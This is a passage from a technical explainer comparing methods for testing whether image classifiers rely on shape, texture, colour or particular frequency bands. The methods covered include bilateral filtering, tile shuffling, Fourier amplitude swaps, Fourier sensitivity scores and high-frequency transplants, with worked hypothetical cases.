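By these measures, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling leaves less than a quarter of the structure. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore probably lose more accuracy from shuffling than from filtering. A fairer comparison would apply each manipulation at several strengths and plot accuracy against the amount of each cue that remains. The human results are still a useful reference, because people saw the same images and lost much less accuracy from shuffling than the basic ResNet-50 did.

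High-frequency energy is also an uncertain measure of texture. Fur raises it, but so do whiskers and the thin line of a jaw, which are local shape. A coarse texture, such as a giraffe's patches, adds little to it. The check confirms that the filter removed fine detail, but whether that detail was texture depends on the picture.

Shuffling also creates problems, because cutting up the image adds artificial straight edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which may help a network cope with such artefacts.

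An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues suggests that the tiles still hold plenty of information. BagNet, a network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, included the right class in its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for ResNet-50. Most patches of that size fit inside a 37-pixel tile and stay intact when the tiles are shuffled. The basic ResNet-50 must therefore either use contours longer than a tile or be disrupted by the cuts.

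The findings conflict less than the two titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, and their definition of texture can include small shapes. Burgert and colleagues measured how much performance a network loses when a cue is suppressed, and they counted small shapes as local shape. A network that recognises short, fine contours could therefore give "texture" answers in the first test and depend on "local shape" in the second.

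The subject of the images also matters. In a second experiment, Burgert and colleagues applied the same alterations to ResNet-50 networks trained on different kinds of image. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape, while those trained on medical images were the most dependent on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images were the most dependent on texture. A result from ImageNet photographs therefore needs a new test before it is applied to tissue scans.

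### Filtering and Fourier sensitivity

A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a cutoff and deletes the rest, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Both complement FDA because they remove phases as well as amplitudes, while FDA changes only amplitudes. Suppose an FDA swap with a half-width of 20 cycles leaves accuracy intact, but deleting the same low frequencies ruins it. The model then probably relies on the layout those frequencies carry, though not on their exact strengths.

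Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, applied low-pass filters to 224-pixel photographs from 25 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 scored 84.6 per cent on the originals, 77.2 per cent when the filter kept only waves up to 37 cycles per image, and 54.2 per cent when it kept only those up to 20 cycles. The model can therefore recognise many of these images from the coarse waves that FDA alters, without any fine detail.

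Filtering may again lower accuracy because the filtered images are unfamiliar to the network. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, an ordinary network's accuracy dropped from 94.9 to 18.6 per cent when the filter kept only frequencies up to 5 cycles. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained another network with a penalty for responding to higher frequencies, and it scored 78.3 per cent on the same filtered images. The filtered images therefore still contained information that the ordinary network could not use. High-pass filtering is harder to interpret because it removes most of a photograph's contrast. The result often looks blank, and boosting the contrast changes the amplitudes further.

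Fourier sensitivity avoids altered images altogether. For each image, a program computes the gradient of the model's loss, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the size of its error. The program averages the gradient over the colour channels and takes its Fourier transform, *F*. The score for the ring of waves at *k* cycles per image is

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\geq 1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

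where *r* is the distance from the DC term, rounded to a whole number. Adding the scores from *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>20</sub> gives the share of sensitivity inside a circular window of 20 cycles. Outer rings hold more coefficients, so a model equally sensitive to every wave would still score higher at *k* = 40 than at *k* = 20. The sum also leaves out the DC term, and therefore average colour.

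Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged the scores over 1,000 images per dataset. ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially middle ones. CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, while networks trained on photographs of house numbers were most sensitive to low frequencies. Adversarial training shifted sensitivity towards low frequencies on all three datasets. A network's frequency preference therefore depends on the images and the training as well as the architecture.

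The score combines sensitivity to amplitude with sensitivity to phase, but a tester can separate them. If *ψ* is the phase of the gradient's wave and *φ* the phase of the image's own wave in the same colour channel, the effect of slightly raising that wave's amplitude is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A(u,v)}=\frac{|F(u,v)|}{WH}\cos(\psi-\varphi)$$

where *L* is the loss and *F* here is the transform for that one channel. This is the quantity closest to an FDA swap. It holds only for very small changes, however, and a swap can double or halve an amplitude. A model may ignore a slight change in colour and still fail when the whole picture turns blue.

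### Low frequencies and shape

Researchers often treat reliance on low frequencies as a sign of reliance on shape. Some evidence supports this for photographs of objects. In their phase-exchange study, Garity and colleagues computed a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to each model, then averaged the frequencies in the heatmap's Fourier transform, weighted by their energy. More accurate models had lower averages. Models with more shape bias on the cue-conflict images also more often followed the image that supplied the phases in a full-spectrum exchange.

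The heatmap score can mislead, because a heatmap's frequencies can differ from those of the cue the model uses. If a model recognises a cat by its fur, the heatmap may light up evenly over the whole body, which is a low-frequency pattern even though the fine hairs are high-frequency detail. The comparison with people in the phase exchange is also hard to assess, because Garity and colleagues do not describe how they tested people.

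For other kinds of image, low frequencies have little to do with shape. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, the 2026 study of models that rely on a few coarse components, covers tissue scans, fabrics and photographs of the ground, which contain no objects with clear outlines. The researchers used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to delete one group of similar frequencies at a time from the test images. The lowest component alone accounted for 28 per cent of accuracy on ground photographs. The contributions of different frequency groups were much more even on CIFAR-10.

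The researchers attribute these low-frequency cues to shading, camera effects and other background features. The models' errors fit this explanation. Even mild fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, cut accuracy by up to 70 per cent, while mild blur hardly affected it. A model can therefore rely on low frequencies because the photographs of one class happen to be darker than those of another.

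Deleting the lowest-frequency component (the DC term) removes an image's average colour entirely. Swapping that term with FDA is a gentler test of whether a model depends on average colour, because it replaces one plausible colour with another.

What a model appears to rely on can depend heavily on the test. CLIP was the most human-like network in Burgert and colleagues' experiment with everyday objects. In the low-frequency study, a classifier built on CLIP's features relied heavily on the four lowest components of ground photographs, which contributed 14, 8, 15 and 11 per cent. The studies used different images and different ways of obtaining a label, so both results can be right.

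### Transplanting high frequencies

Most of these tests remove or weaken a cue, which can show that the cue is necessary for a model. To show that a cue is sufficient, a test must add it to a picture that lacks it. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) did this with a small convolutional network that identifies which of 25 image generators produced a picture, with 98.9 per cent accuracy on test images. The network remained accurate when low frequencies were removed, but its accuracy fell sharply without the high ones.

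They then built hybrids from the low frequencies of a host image and the high frequencies of a generated donor:

$$I_{\text{hybrid}}=\text{low-pass}(I_{\text{host}})+\alpha\,\text{high-pass}(I_{\text{donor}})$$

The cutoff was 0.25 cycles per pixel, so the transplanted waves were at most four pixels long. In a 224-pixel image, that cutoff is 56 cycles, far beyond the usual FDA windows. The host was a real photograph, a flat grey field or a picture from another generator. For all three, the network classified the image as the donor generator's more often as *α* increased. The grey field contained no other cues to the generator, so the fine detail alone was enough to produce that classification.

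Livne and colleagues also cut the donor's detail into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and shuffled the blocks before adding them. The network still followed the donor, though less strongly, so most of the signal did not depend on the overall arrangement of the detail.

The finding concerns the traces that generators leave, and does not show that fine detail is enough to recognise a cat. The same design can test object classifiers, but the shuffled version is then essential, because the high frequencies of a cat photograph include the cat's outline as thin lines. The classifier could therefore use shape to answer correctly on a grey field. A transplant carries over the donor's edges, unlike the high-frequency swap, which keeps the source's phases.

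### A model stable under FDA but harmed by texture suppression

None of these studies ran FDA alongside the other tests, so the two cases below are invented. Suppose a classifier scores 76 per cent on ordinary photographs, 75 per cent after an FDA swap with a half-width of 11 cycles, and 50 per cent after bilateral filtering.

These results are consistent. The swap left every hair in place and the filter smoothed the hairs away, so the classifier probably depends on fine detail and tolerates changes in colour and lighting. That detail could be fur, which is texture, or whiskers and the rims of eyes, which are local shape. Alternatively, the classifier may only need pictures to look as sharp as usual.

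A variation on the shuffled transplant can separate these explanations. The tester subtracts the filtered image from the original, which isolates the detail that the filter removed. Adding this detail back intact restores the original exactly. The tester instead shuffles it in small blocks first, and makes a second version with shuffled detail from a different class:

| Result | Likely explanation |
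|---|---|
| The image's own shuffled detail restores accuracy, and detail from another class draws answers towards that class | Fine texture is evidence of class |
| Shuffled detail from either class restores accuracy | The classifier needs normal sharpness |
| Neither restores accuracy | The position of fine edges matters, which points to local shape, or the block edges do harm |

Blocks of 8 pixels also break up any texture whose pattern repeats over a longer distance, so the test needs several block sizes. If accuracy recovers only with larger blocks, the cue may be a coarser texture or a small part such as an eye. Cue-conflict images would be less useful here because their textures contain local shapes too.

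### A model harmed by FDA but with a high shape bias

Suppose another classifier has a shape bias of 85 per cent, but its accuracy falls from 76 to 60 per cent after an amplitude swap with a half-width of 20 cycles. These results would contradict each other if amplitude were the same thing as texture. The first check is what share of the cue-conflict images the classifier assigned to either the shape or the texture category. If the share was only 30 per cent, the shape bias describes a minority of its answers and is weak evidence about how it classifies ordinary photographs.

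If the classifier's shape bias is high, it may be sensitive to the swap because it uses shape. A swap with a window of 20 cycles changes the contrast of outlines, and faded outlines are harder to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent by training it on stylised images, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that such training also shifts sensitivity towards lower frequencies. So a high shape bias and a weakness to FDA could well occur together.

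The other likely explanation is that the classifier uses colour or lighting as well as shape. Cue-conflict images might not reveal this, because their colours come largely from the texture picture and so tend to conflict with the shape. A classifier that goes by shape in those cases may still benefit from colour when the two agree.

Narrower swaps are the best way to tell whether accuracy fell because the swap changed colour or lighting cues or because it weakened outlines. The tester swaps the DC term alone, then the waves up to 2 cycles, and separately the ring from 12 to 20 cycles, leaving the lower frequencies unchanged. If the first two swaps cause most of the drop in accuracy and the wrong answers follow the donor's class, the model is using colour or broad lighting as evidence of class. Repeating the test with greyscale versions of the source and donor can then show which cue it uses,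 because a lighting cue should survive the loss of colour. If the drop comes mainly from the ring and the wrong answers are scattered over many classes, weakened outlines are the better explanation. Accuracy should then fall most for the images whose outlines lost the most contrast, which the tester can measure along the object's edge before and after the swap.
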